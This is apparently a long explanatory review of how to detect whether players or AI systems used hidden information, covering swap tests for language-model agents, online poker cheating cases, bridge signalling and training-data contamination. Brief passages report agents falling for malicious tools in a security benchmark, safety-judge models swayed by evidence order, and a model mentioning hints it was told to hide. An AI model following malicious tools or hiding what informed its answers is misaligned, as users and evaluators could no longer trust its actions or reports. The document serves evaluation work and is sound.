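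*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter separation for Werewolf, a game in which a few secret werewolves try to eliminate the other players. Only the game engine stores the roles, and each agent receives text containing what its role may know. To check that the separation works, an evaluator could swap the roles of a werewolf and a villager before anyone has spoken and see whether an uninformed player's first accusation changes. To test later votes, the evaluator would have to replay the same speeches, because werewolves and villagers talk differently.

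A more subtle leak appeared in an experiment on making groups of agents faster. Language models convert each message into internal numerical encodings, and *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) proposes storing and reusing these encodings instead of recalculating them. The paper tested this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, called Alice and Bob, playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Bob saw only Alice's public messages, but the stored encodings of those messages had been computed from text that included Alice's private instructions and thoughts.

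The researchers changed Alice's secret instructions and measured how often Bob cooperated. They also fine-tuned the model to imitate its behaviour without the stored encodings.

| Alice's secret instruction | Encodings recalculated | Encodings reused | Reused, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% |

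When the researchers recalculated the encodings, Bob's behaviour still differed by about 15 points depending on whether Alice's instructions were "always cooperate" or "always defect". Those instructions could change what Alice said to Bob, so this gap is not a leak. Reusing the encodings roughly doubled the gap, to about 32 points. When the researchers let only the effect of Alice's instructions into the encodings, and not her private thoughts, "always defect" still made Bob much more likely to defect.

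The evidence is strong but less conclusive than in the Kuhn test, because the conversations could diverge after the private planning stage. A stricter test would give Bob the same messages word for word and change only the secret instructions behind the encodings. The researchers also asked Bob to predict Alice's choice and found no evidence that Bob could identify her strategy, so an evaluator who relied on Bob's answers would have missed the leak.

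### One model writing every part

Simulated conversations between people can leak much more information when one language model writes all the parts. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three set-ups using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. In "script" mode, one model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, separate models played the characters, and each had only its own character's information. "Mindreaders" mode also used separate models, but each was given the other character's information as well.

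In one task, two strangers at a party had to find a mutual friend, each using a private list of friends. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in script mode, compared with 39% in agents mode. One scripted character opened by asking why the other had come to the party, then immediately asked about Jacob, the mutual friend.

The effect was even larger in a bargaining task over second-hand goods, where the characters reached a deal in 94% of scripted conversations but only 30% of those between separate agents. GPT-4 also graded how well the characters achieved their goals, and across all tasks the scripted conversations scored significantly higher.

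Hidden information explains only part of the gap between script and agents modes. In the mutual-friend task, mindreaders scored about as well as scripts, so access to the other side's information seems to account for the gain. In bargaining, mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts. In script mode, a single model writes both sides and can make them agree, which separate models cannot do even if they know each other's limits. Comparing only script and agents modes would not have separated the effect of shared knowledge from the effect of shared control.

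A swap test would isolate the effect of the hidden knowledge. The evaluator would keep one character's list fixed and change the other's, so that the mutual friend is Jacob in half the runs and Chris in the rest. If the characters have not yet exchanged useful information, the first suggestion from the character with the fixed list should not depend on which friend they share.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information each simulated character receives. They found that published studies often leave this out, and they had to read the code of one well-known simulation to find out which mode it used.

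### Swaps that change other information

Changing a hidden fact often changes what the system will legitimately see later. *Opacity Issues in Games with Imperfect Information* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli, 2011) gives a rule for updating an information set. After each action, the new set contains every position that could have followed from the old set and matches the new observation. Once two hidden states lead to different observations, they belong to different information sets, and the system may treat them differently.

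In Kuhn poker, an honest player can appear to be peeking because the opponent's hidden card affects whether the opponent bets, which the player is allowed to see. Suppose the player holds the queen and always checks, then calls any bet. The equilibrium opponent bets every king but only a third of jacks, so the player calls in every king hand and a third of jack hands without peeking. If the evaluator counted only hands where the opponent bet, the calling rate would be 100% against both cards.

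In negotiations, a system may learn hidden information from the other side's own messages. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested language models negotiating with private information, without telling them which details were sensitive. GPT-4 fully disclosed 11.0% of its private information and partly disclosed another 48.8%. An opponent who acts on such a disclosure has used permitted information, unless the evaluator's rules exclude it.

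Hints are harder to spot than outright disclosures. *SNEAK* (2026) measures them by giving a message and a list of possible secret words to a model that hasn't been given the secret. The more probability this model assigns to the right word, the more the message revealed. An evaluator could use the same method before a swap test to check whether the visible messages reveal the hidden fact.

Incidental details can also reveal hidden facts. A harness might list the true card first, put a player's role in a file name or take longer to load one kind of hand. Alvim and colleagues describe a classic timing leak, in which a password checker stops at the first wrong character, so its running time reveals how much of the guess was correct.

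Bounite and Iklassov found an unintended ordering effect in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents fall for malicious tools. The attackers' tools all had names beginning with capital letters, and the harmless ones had lowercase names. Computers usually sort capitals before lowercase letters, so alphabetical sorting put the attackers' tools first. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 193 of 400 cases with this order and 118 with the reverse order. Order also affects some recent models in other settings. When Bounite and Iklassov rearranged the evidence about proposed actions, six of seven models acting as safety judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the proposals, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%.

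If order or timing depends on the hidden state in normal use, it is a real privileged channel and the swap test should detect it. If the evaluator introduced the dependence while building the test, the result is a false alarm. Evaluators can prevent this by shuffling items independently of the hidden state. They can also run a control in which names or positions change but the hidden facts do not.

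### Leaks that a swap test can miss

A system can receive hidden information without acting on it. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, fine-tuning brought Bob's cooperation rates close to those without the leak, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The stored encodings still contained traces of Alice's private information, and the researchers warned that fine-tuning gives no strict guarantee. A swap test can show that behaviour no longer depends on a channel in the situations tested, but confirming that the channel is closed requires inspecting the harness.

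The effect of information on a game may be hard to trace. Gao and colleagues gave Werewolf agents running estimates of who the werewolves were, calculated only from permitted information. In 200 pairs of games with matched seeds, the villagers' side won 39.0% with the estimates and 20.5% without them. Yet the agents' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time. The villagers' side also benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the villagers' side did. Gao and colleagues therefore did not attribute the improvement to a particular cause. Testing individual votes while changing only the estimates would show more directly which decisions the estimates influence.

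The swap must also reach the place where the information leaks. If a poker program reads cards from a server's memory, changing them only in a separate test copy won't change what it reads. An answer stored in a model's weights during training is even harder to swap, so evaluators usually edit the question and check whether the model still gives the old answer. With reasoning models, researchers can insert a hint in the prompt and see whether the answer follows it.

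Closed commercial systems are harder to test because the evaluator may be unable to erase a system's memory, fix its random seed or know when the company has updated it. Even with the same open model and identical settings, Bounite and Iklassov found that two servers gave different results on up to 116 of 397 cases. An evaluator who ran all the aces on Monday and all the worthless hands on Tuesday could easily mistake a change of server for a leak. Running both kinds of hand in random order over the same period reduces this risk, and using new accounts can limit what the system remembers from earlier runs. But the evaluator still has to control the hidden facts, which is impossible when the only evidence is a poker site's record of hands already played.

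## Can a record of play show that a player saw hidden cards?

A record of play can show that a player saw hidden cards if it covers enough hands and includes the cards that everyone held. The evaluator can't change the cards in a recorded game, but the shuffle has already varied them at random. The evaluator can therefore estimate how strongly an honest player's decisions would correlate with the hidden cards, then check whether the suspect's decisions correlate more strongly.

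### Two cheating cases in online poker

In August 2007, professional poker player Todd Witteles lost $15,000 on the site Absolute Poker to an account called Greycat, which made large bets with weak hands and kept winning. A month later, an account called Potripper won a tournament there and collected $428,520. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), which reports an investigation by The Washington Post and CBS, says that Potripper won all 20 hands against the last opponent, Marco Johnson.

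Twenty straight wins are weaker evidence that a player saw hidden cards than they seem. If each player had an even chance of winning each hand, the probability of such a streak would be about one in a million. But many hands end with a fold, so an aggressive player can win well over half of all hands. At 70% per hand, the probability rises to about one in 1,250.

Records covering more hands gave stronger evidence. Michael Josem, an Australian poker player, plotted win rate against how often each player put money into the pot for 5,251 accounts that had each played more than 500 hands (*Outlier*, 2007). One account entered pots very often and still won far more than anyone else. Danforth put its win rate at 15 standard deviations above the mean (*Catching an Online Poker Cheater with Data Mining*, 2008). The luckiest of 5,251 equally skilled players would usually be about 3.5 to 4 standard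 deviations above the mean.

Schneier on Security's *Cheating in Online Poker* points out the single outlier in another chart, which compared players' aggression on the river, the last round of betting. Poker players usually measure aggression as the ratio of bets and raises to calls. Someone who can see the opponent's cards has little reason to call on the river, because they can raise with the better hand and fold or bluff with the worse one. They should therefore make almost none of the losing calls that every honest player makes.

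The site's data then showed how the cards could have leaked. Johnson asked for a record of his hands and received a spreadsheet of 65,000 lines. According to Freakonomics' *The Absolute Poker Cheating Scandal Blown Wide Open*, it listed every player's cards, the accounts observing each table and everyone's internet addresses. Potripper folded the first two hands. An observer joined at the third, and Potripper then did not fold before the flop (the first shared cards) for 20 minutes, until another player held a pair of kings. Players traced the observer to the servers that hosted the site. The two early folds are weak evidence because most players fold often, but 20 minutes without a fold before the flop is unusual, and the observer's address suggested that the information came through privileged access to the site.

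Absolute Poker first denied that any account could see other players' cards, then admitted an internal breach in October 2007. Its regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, found that the cheating had lasted about six weeks and involved seven usernames. *KGC Fines Absolute Poker $500,000 for Security Breach* (Pajich, 2008) reports that a user with ties to the company had exploited a flaw in how the site recorded hands. The commission also found that the company had deleted some of its logs.

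In January 2008, players raised similar suspicions about NioNio, an account on the sister site UltimateBet that had won $300,000 in 3,000 hands. Josem compared it with 870 other accounts and placed its win rate 10 standard deviations above the mean, according to an MSNBC investigation reposted as *UltimateBet Online Poker Cheat Scandal Blown Wide Open* (2008). Card Player reports that the next month the company found unauthorised code in an old auditing system that revealed cards during play.

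The Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008) said it had "clear and convincing evidence" that one individual was mainly responsible for the cheating, though his lawyer denied the allegations. It fined UltimateBet $1.5 million and ordered it not to delete or alter its logs. The final decision, quoted in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, identified 23 cheating accounts with 117 usernames, active between June 2003 and December 2007. Win rates had exposed the accounts but could not show who was using them, so the commission relied on devices, internet addresses and money transfers to identify the person behind them.

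### Comparing decisions made with the same information

A player's own cards and the opponents' bets carry information about the hidden cards, so an honest player's actions can correlate with them, as in the Kuhn poker examples above. The correlation will be stronger for players who read the betting well, so an evaluator who relied on the raw correlation would accuse some of the best honest players.

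The evaluator therefore has to compare decisions within one information set, as in a swap test. For a record of play, it helps to write the earlier condition for honest play the other way round:

P(h | I, a) = P(h | I),

which means that the player's action reveals nothing more about the hidden cards once the evaluator knows what the player saw.

Suppose a Kuhn poker player holds the queen, checks and faces a bet from the equilibrium opponent described earlier. This opponent bets every king and a third of jacks, so the hidden card is a king three times in four. For an honest player, that chance is the same whether they call or fold, however often they call. If a record contains ten such calls, the probability that an honest player would have made all ten against jacks is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million.

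Because the same situation almost never occurs twice in Texas hold'em, the evaluator can take one decision from each hand and list the cards the opponent could have held, weighting each holding by how likely the opponent was to bet as they did with it. The evaluator then redraws the opponent's cards from this list many times and measures how well the player's actions suit the redrawn cards. Apart from luck, the actions of a player who did not see the hidden cards should suit the real cards no better than the redrawn ones.

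The weights are the weakest part of this method. Evaluators can calculate them exactly if the opponent is a program with a known strategy, but must estimate them if the opponent is human. A skilled player might know an opponent's habits better than the evaluators do, and the player's good decisions would then look like peeking.

Another problem is that ordinary hand records usually show an opponent's cards only if the hand reached a showdown. If a player folds to a stronger hand, there is no showdown, so the record doesn't show whether the fold was right. Johnson's spreadsheet avoided this bias because it included the cards from every hand.

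A cheat may also see something less specific than cards. In a later case at GGPoker, a forum user pointed to an account's abnormal win rate. Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines Superuser Breach* quotes the company's explanation that the account's owner could use leaked data to estimate his probability of winning. To catch this kind of leak, an evaluator should check whether the player's decisions follow his true chance of winning more closely than the visible information allows.

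### Removing luck from the results

Evaluators who use winnings can reduce the number of hands they need by adjusting for lucky deals. First, they estimate what each deal is worth to an honest player. Then they calculate

adjusted result = actual result − (value of this deal − average value of all deals).

In Kuhn poker, an honest first player who never bluffs wins an average of 4/3 chips when they have the king and the opponent has the jack. Their average over all deals is −1/18. If they win two chips on this deal, the adjusted result is 2 − (4/3 + 1/18) = 11/18.

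The part in brackets averages zero over all deals, so the adjustment doesn't change the long-run average of an honest player or a peeker. But it reduces the honest player's standard deviation from 1.18 chips per hand to 0.47. With the same error rates as before, the evaluator needs about 13 hands instead of 59 to detect a player who always peeks, and about 970 instead of 5,700 to detect one who peeks on a tenth of hands.

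*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended this approach to luck in the players' own random choices. The method requires knowing the strategy of at least one player. It treats that player's choices as further chance events and averages the result over the private cards the player could have held. Burch and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed way of valuing positions, although more accurate values remove more luck.

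In simulated games of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by just over 68%, from about 26 chips per hand to 8, so an evaluator would need only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Adjusting for the cards alone reduced it by 18%. Raw results are so noisy that when professionals beat the program Claudico in 2015 by more than nine big blinds per hundred hands, a huge margin, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance after 80,000 hands.

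However, full AIVAT can hide the gain from peeking at the known player's cards, because it assumes that the other player would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. Suppose a peeker with the queen calls a bet because the known player has the jack, and wins two chips. AIVAT replaces this win with an average over the cards the known player could have held, which is (3/4 × −2) + (1/4 × 2) = −1 chip, the same as folding. Adjusting only for the deal avoids this problem. Since both methods give an honest player the same long-run average, a lasting gap between them would be further evidence of peeking.

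Evaluators also have to choose the values before they see the data. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows why, using 10,000 hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals. Tuning the values separately for each claim produced overwhelming statistical evidence that every player had won and also that every player had lost.

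### Hidden codes in bridge

In bridge, two partners who can't see each other's cards play against another pair. They may signal through their choice of card, but not through how they place it on the table. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2025) examines an allegation that the professional pair Fantoni and Nunes used a code in which a player placed their first card vertically if they held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and horizontally otherwise.

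Boonstra and Meester compare two hypotheses. Under the first, the pair used this code and followed it correctly with probability p, which allows for mistakes. Under the second, they placed each card horizontally with some fixed probability q, regardless of what they held. All values of q are equally likely in advance. If m of n cards match the code and k are horizontal, the likelihood ratio is

p^m (1 − p)^(n − m) / ∫₀¹ q^k (1 − q)^(n − k) dq.

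This ratio measures how much more probable the observed placements are if the pair used the code than if they placed cards at random. In the record, 83 of 85 cards matched the code and 45 were horizontal. With p = 0.9, Boonstra and Meester report a ratio of about 4 × 10^19, although their formula and counts give about 4 × 10^20.

An evaluator finds the odds that the pair used the code by multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the evidence. The prior odds also need to account for how the accusers found the code. If they searched for a code that fits the data, they could find one even in random placements. With only 15 cards, a given code has about a 0.4% chance of matching at least 13 by luck, so someone who tried 1,000 unrelated codes would expect about four to fit.

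Boonstra and Meester deal with this by dividing the prior probability of cheating among the M codes that a pair might realistically use. M can't be very large, because a code has to help the players and be simple enough to follow during a game. If the prior probability of cheating is one in a million and there are 1,000 possible codes, the prior odds for this code are about one in a billion. A likelihood ratio above 10^19 would still give final odds of more than ten billion to one.

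These odds are only as reliable as the two hypotheses. For example, people who already knew the alleged code might have recorded ambiguous placements as matching it. If the chance of errors large enough to make an innocent pair's record fit the code were one in a million, the evidence could favour the code by at most about a million to one. The Court of Arbitration for Sport lifted the pair's ban in January 2018 because it did not consider the allegation proved to the required standard.

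Boonstra and Meester's second case shows how much the likelihood ratio depends on what the innocent explanation is assumed to allow. In 2017, the Houston Astros baseball team banged on a trash can to tell batters which type of pitch was coming. For 267 pitches against the New York Yankees, the likelihood ratio was about 3.4 × 10^30. Because earlier games had almost no bangs, this calculation assumed that innocent banging would accompany at most 10% of pitches. If it had allowed any rate, as in the bridge case, the ratio would have been about 10^8, which is still strong evidence.

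### False accusations among many players

Even a very accurate test will flag some honest players if a site tests enough people. Suppose a test wrongly flags one honest player in 10,000. A site that applies it to 100,000 honest players will flag about ten of them. If the site also has 20 cheats and the test catches 80% of them, 16 of the 26 flagged players will be cheats. With only two cheats, fewer than one in seven flagged players would be guilty.

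The site can reduce this problem by testing the flagged players again on new hands, excluding those that first raised suspicion. If the results of the two tests are independent, the chance that any of the ten honest players fails both is about one in 1,000.

The same problem arises when people notice a remarkable result without running a formal test. Card Player gives the example of someone who reports an impressive winning run online, and advises readers to ask how many similar players didn't post.

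In 2019, a commentator publicly accused Mike Postle, a regular in livestreamed games at Stones Gambling Hall in California, of cheating. The cards contained electronic tags so that the broadcast could show everyone's hand. Pocket's *The Cheating Scandal That Ripped the Poker World Apart* describes Postle folding to an opponent who turned out to have the best possible hand. Schneier on Security's *Cheating at Professional Poker* (2019) quotes a forum user who counted that Postle had won in 62 of 69 sessions and made more than $250,000 in 277 hours.

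The chance that an honest player would win at least 62 of 69 sessions depends on how often they usually win. It is about one in 13,000 for someone who wins 70% of sessions and about one in 44 for someone who wins 80%. Because the streams showed the players' cards, analyzing individual decisions could have provided stronger evidence than counting winning sessions.

Stones said it had investigated and found no evidence of cheating (The Ringer, 2019). A group of players sued Postle and the casino, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2020 on legal grounds. Most of the players later settled with the casino, and no court found that Postle had cheated.

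### Applying these methods to AI agents

These methods work best for AI agents that play games with randomly dealt hidden information. The harness can record every hidden card, and if the opponent is a program, the evaluator can often obtain the exact probability of each of the opponent's actions. A transcript also records the messages and tool results the agent received, whereas a poker site can't record everything a human player sees. Evaluators need to keep the original logs and choose their analysis before looking at the results. Anyone who screens 100,000 transcripts will face the false-alarm problem described above.

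Most AI benchmarks have no random deal. A coding task has the same bug and the same hidden fix in every run, so the log contains no cases where the agent saw the same bug report but the hidden fix was different. An evaluator can make this comparison by randomising the answer key or running a swap test, but not by analysing old logs.

Comparing AI systems with each other is also less informative than comparing poker players. Josem could compare a suspect with thousands of people, but there are far fewer leading AI models, and a new one may be much better than the rest for legitimate reasons. Running the same model 1,000 times doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same weights. If the model learned the test answers during training, every run can benefit from them, and none will stand out. The transcript won't record the leak either, because it happened before the test began.

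## Is it a leak if hidden information was used only in training?

Many strong programs for card and board games have access to the whole game state during training, but only to their own part of it during play. This is legitimate only if the finished program receives nothing but permitted information and its training did not reveal the hidden facts of the test cases. The second condition is easy to meet in poker because every hand is a new random deal. A program trained on a billion hands with its opponents' cards visible learns how betting relates to cards, but not what the next opponent holds. By contrast, a mathematics question has the same answer every time, so a model trained on that answer may recall it instead of solving the question.

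### A critic that sees every card

Many of these programs learn by a method called actor-critic. One neural network, the actor, chooses the moves, and another, the critic, estimates how well the player will do. Training makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if worse. In the asymmetric version, the critic receives the full state and the actor receives only what a player would see. The finished program can play without the critic.

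In Kuhn poker, the actor doesn't learn to use the opponent's hidden card even when the critic sees it. When the actor holds the queen and faces a bet from the equilibrium opponent, calling is worth three chips more than folding if the opponent has the jack, and one chip less if the opponent has the king. The critic sees which card it is, but the actor doesn't, so the actor has to call at the same rate against both. This opponent has the king in three out of four such hands, so the critic's feedback on calling averages (1/4 × 3) + (3/4 × −1) = 0, and the actor correctly learns that calling and folding are equally good. Seeing the card makes the critic's feedback less noisy because it helps separate good decisions from lucky deals.

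*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) showed that the critic can use any signal that depends on the hidden state, instead of the full state, without biasing the actor's training. In the paper's experiments, carefully chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

*PerfectDou* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used an asymmetric critic for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, races two cooperating peasants to get rid of their cards. Training used hidden cards in two ways: the critic saw all three hands, and the program received extra rewards based on how many plays each side needed to empty its hand. Yang and colleagues trained four versions for a billion steps each and tested them on 100,000 decks against DouZero, an earlier program with about ten times as much training.

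| Critic sees all hands | Reward uses all hands | Games won | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 52.4% | +0.014 |
| No | Yes | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| Yes | No | 54.0% | −0.201 |
| No | No | 34.6% | −0.709 |

Hiding the other players' hands from the critic reduced the winning rate by only 3.8 percentage points when the reward still used them, but by 19.4 points when the reward didn't use them either. Someone who tested only the critic would have underestimated the role of hidden information. Some of the reward's benefit may come from giving the program more frequent feedback.

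Yang and colleagues also report that PerfectDou needed about a tenth as many training samples as DouZero. This is a fair comparison of two ways to build a player, but not of how fast programs learn from what a player can see, because only PerfectDou trained with the other players' hands. DouZero chooses its moves using its value estimates, so giving those estimates the hidden cards would have made it cheat during play.

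PerfectDou has lost its lead to the program in Fan and Farina's *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which beat it by an average of 0.152 points per game over 100,000 deals. The newer program was also trained with a critic that had full information.

### Removing the hidden information gradually

Suphx, a mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia, gave the hidden information to the actor itself and then took it away. In four-player Japanese mahjong, what a player can see is consistent with more than 10^48 hidden states on average. In *Suphx*, Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) first trained an "oracle" that saw the opponents' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. As training continued, they randomly switched off a growing share of the hidden inputs, from none to all. The resulting player used only visible information and placed above 99.99%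 of ranked human players on Tenhou, a popular mahjong site. In separate tests, agents trained this way did better than agents that trained on the same number of games but never saw the hidden tiles.

*Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (Heymann and Lanctot, 2025) lets the learning player see hidden information but penalises it for acting on it. The penalty depends on how far the player's action probabilities in each hidden state differ from their average over the information set. Suppose a Kuhn poker player holding the queen calls every bet from a jack and folds to every bet from a king. A quarter of the bets come from jacks, so the average calling rate is 25%, and the player is penalised for departing from it. The algorithm outputs the averaged strategy, which calls 25% of the time against either card and so has no leak, whatever the size of the penalty.

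Heymann and Lanctot tested progressive hiding in a small cooperative game. Alice knows a hidden fact and can signal it to Bob only by choosing heads or tails. Bob can respond or pass, and passing is attractive until the two have settled on a signal, so learning tends to stall with Bob passing. A standard algorithm never reached the target payoff in 1,000 runs, while progressive hiding reached it in 48% of runs. The method has not yet been shown to work in large or competitive games.

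### Searching imagined deals

Some programs also use complete states during play, but they guess the hidden part. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes a widely used method of this kind.

1. Draw a hidden state that is consistent with what the player has seen.
2. Try each possible move in that state and estimate the result as if everyone could see everything.
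3. Repeat with many other hidden states.
4. Choose the move with the best average result.

Perfect information Monte Carlo has worked well in bridge and in the German card game skat. It does not leak, because it starts from what the player knows. However, it makes a reasoning error called strategy fusion, in which it assumes the player can follow a different plan in each hidden state, even when the player can't tell the states apart.

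Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. A player can take 0.6 points and stop, or continue and name the colour, which earns 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong. The player can also give up 0.2 points to look at the card before naming the colour.

| Plan | Value estimated by the search | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Continue without looking | 1.0 | 0.0 |
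| Pay to look, then name the colour | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The search treats the player as certain to name the colour correctly, whichever colour it samples, so it chooses to continue without looking, which is the worst plan. Goodman (2019) points out in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* that the method never finds moves whose purpose is to gather information.

Strategy fusion can also make a search too pessimistic. Arjonilla and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can either leave and lose 0.6 points or make a hidden choice and play on. Playing on is worth 0 on average, but the search values it as if the opponent will always know the choice and beat it, so it selects leaving.

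Training on open states has similar problems. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, trained networks to predict the average value of the possible hidden states, and acknowledged that cases where these averages mislead are easy to construct. *ScrofaZero* (2021), about a program that learned the card game gongzhu with all hands visible, notes that this training may downplay bluffing.

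Arjonilla and colleagues reduce the error by delaying the point at which the search treats the cards as visible. Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, instead uses a "belief network" that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*) trained this network on games Ataraxos had played against itself, where the true pieces were available. During a real game, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the network, then simulates play using a policy that gives each player only their own information.

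Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its rating was 2218 with the trained belief network and 2148 with beliefs calculated as if the opponent had moved at random, although the margins of error overlap slightly. A version for dou dizhu beat PerfectDou by 0.199 points per game with search and 0.152 without it. The 0.152 figure matches Fan and Farina's result, and both researchers worked on Ataraxos, so the network is probably the same.

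Human players said that Ataraxos "feels preternaturally lucky" and always seems to have the right pieces in the right places, but someone playing against a cheat might say the same.

### When the search really leaks

A search has a real leak if it starts from the true hidden state instead of a sampled one. This is an easy mistake to make because the game software already stores the full state, and copying it is simpler than sampling a new one. The copy may also include the order of the undealt cards, which would reveal future draws.

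In the red-or-black game, a leaky search would name the right colour every time and average 1 point, while a search with strategy fusion but no leak would average 0. The two programs might differ by only a line or two of code. In a swap test, only the leaky program's answer would change with the colour of the card.

Goodman describes a less obvious case in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose Alice can see that Bob has a playable card. In a faulty search, the simulated Bob plays it whether or not she gives him a hint, so hints appear worthless. Goodman calls this a leakage of hidden information, but it occurs only in Alice's model of Bob, and Alice has received nothing she shouldn't have. The error also makes her play worse. Goodman's program, which won a 2018 Hanabi competition, avoids this by giving Bob a new random hand, consistent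 with what he knows, whenever the search simulates his turn.

Researchers sometimes give a program the true state on purpose, to measure how much the hidden information helps. Whitehouse, Powley and Cowling did this for dou dizhu in 2011, comparing a "cheating" search that was given every hand with searches that weren't.

The gap between a cheating program and an honest one depends on how well the honest one reasons. In the red-or-black game, the cheating search beats the honest search by 1 point, but the best honest player gives up points to look at the card and averages 0.8. Knowing the card is therefore worth only 0.2 points, and strategy fusion in the honest search accounts for the other 0.8.

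### Copying a teacher that sees everything

A student program that copies a teacher with access to hidden information can learn a poor strategy. In the red-or-black game, the teacher always continues, names the right colour and never pays to look. A student that can't see the card will learn to continue and name each colour half the time, for an average of 0. It won't learn to look, because the teacher never does. Researchers call this loss the imitation gap. Li and colleagues had a related problem with Suphx. Simply copying the oracle worked poorly, which they attributed to the difficulty of mimicking a player with so much more information.

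*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to restrict the teacher to behaviour that the student can usefully copy. An asymmetric critic can also avoid the gap, because it evaluates the student's own moves. But it needs the student's observations as input, because they affect the expected score. With the same red card, a student who has looked can expect to gain 1 point, while one who hasn't can expect 0. Early asymmetric critics gave biased feedback because they used only the hidden state, and later researchers corrected this by adding the student's history.

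### Language models that learn from answers and hints

In 2026, many researchers trained language models with a similar method, on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees extra context (*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, 2026), typically a verified solution (*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, 2026). The student attempts the problem, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point in that attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

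The imitation gap can appear here too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which privileged information caused a relative drop of up to 17% in the scores of models that reason at length, but helped models trained simply to follow instructions. A teacher model that already has the answer stops expressing doubt and checking its work, so the student may learn to skip these steps even though it still needs them.

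General guidance seems to work better than answers. In *DOPD* (2026), students whose teachers saw the final answers did worse than students whose teachers had no extra information. Outlines of the solution steps, without the detailed working, improved results by 8.3 and 10.4 points. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which the method worked when the extra information was a rule shared across problems and failed when it was the answer to one problem.

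These findings suggest that much of the benefit does not come from the answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this, in which the teacher receives a solved but unrelated problem. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites other studies that found gains without solutions to the practice problems.

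Hints used only in training can still leave traces in a model's outputs. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model hints from earlier successful attempts and told it never to mention them, but it mentioned them anyway. A student trained on such outputs might later refer to a hint it never received. An evaluator who finds such a remark in a transcript should check whether the prompt contained the hint before concluding there was a leak.

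### How to verify both conditions

An evaluator can verify that a finished program receives only permitted information by running it on a separate machine that gets only the player's observations. Matches on independent sites offer similar protection because the developers don't run the servers that host the games. Suphx played on Tenhou, and Ataraxos played Niemeijer on Strategus. If separation is impossible, the evaluator can list every input to the program and trace its source. For a program like Suphx, whose network used hidden tiles during training, the evaluator can also put false tiles into the inputs that carried them and check that the action probabilities stay the same.

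The second condition requires test cases whose hidden facts the program couldn't have learned in training. In a card game, the evaluator can freeze the program and then deal new hands with new random seeds. Some deals can repeat from training, as long as the visible cards don't reveal which deal it is. Kuhn poker has only six deals, so a trained player has seen them all, but a player with the queen still can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king.

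For a language model, the evaluator needs to compare the test with everything used in training, including the teacher's solutions and hints, and the attempts that produced them. If the teacher saw the answer to a test question while the student practised it, the student may have learned the answer even if it never appeared in the student's prompts. Developers can check for this in their training records. Outside evaluators who can't see those records can write new questions, or look for signs in the model's behaviour that it learned the old ones.

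## What signs show that the test was in the training data?

A model that trained on a test usually keeps some trace of it. For example, it may assign unusually high probability to the test's wording, or write out test questions that weren't in its prompt. The traces an evaluator can look for depend on their access to the model and its training data. A developer can search the training data itself, and a researcher with an open model can read the probability it gives to each word. A customer of a closed commercial model often sees only its answers.

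### Searching the training data

The usual method is to break each test question into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and flag the question if a long enough run also appears in the training text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) applied this method to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the training corpus of the open model OLMo 2. Of the 346 problems long enough to supply a 15-word run from the middle, 183 had that run in the corpus. Of the 219 long enough to supply a 25-word run, which is very unlikely to match by chance, 77 had a match.

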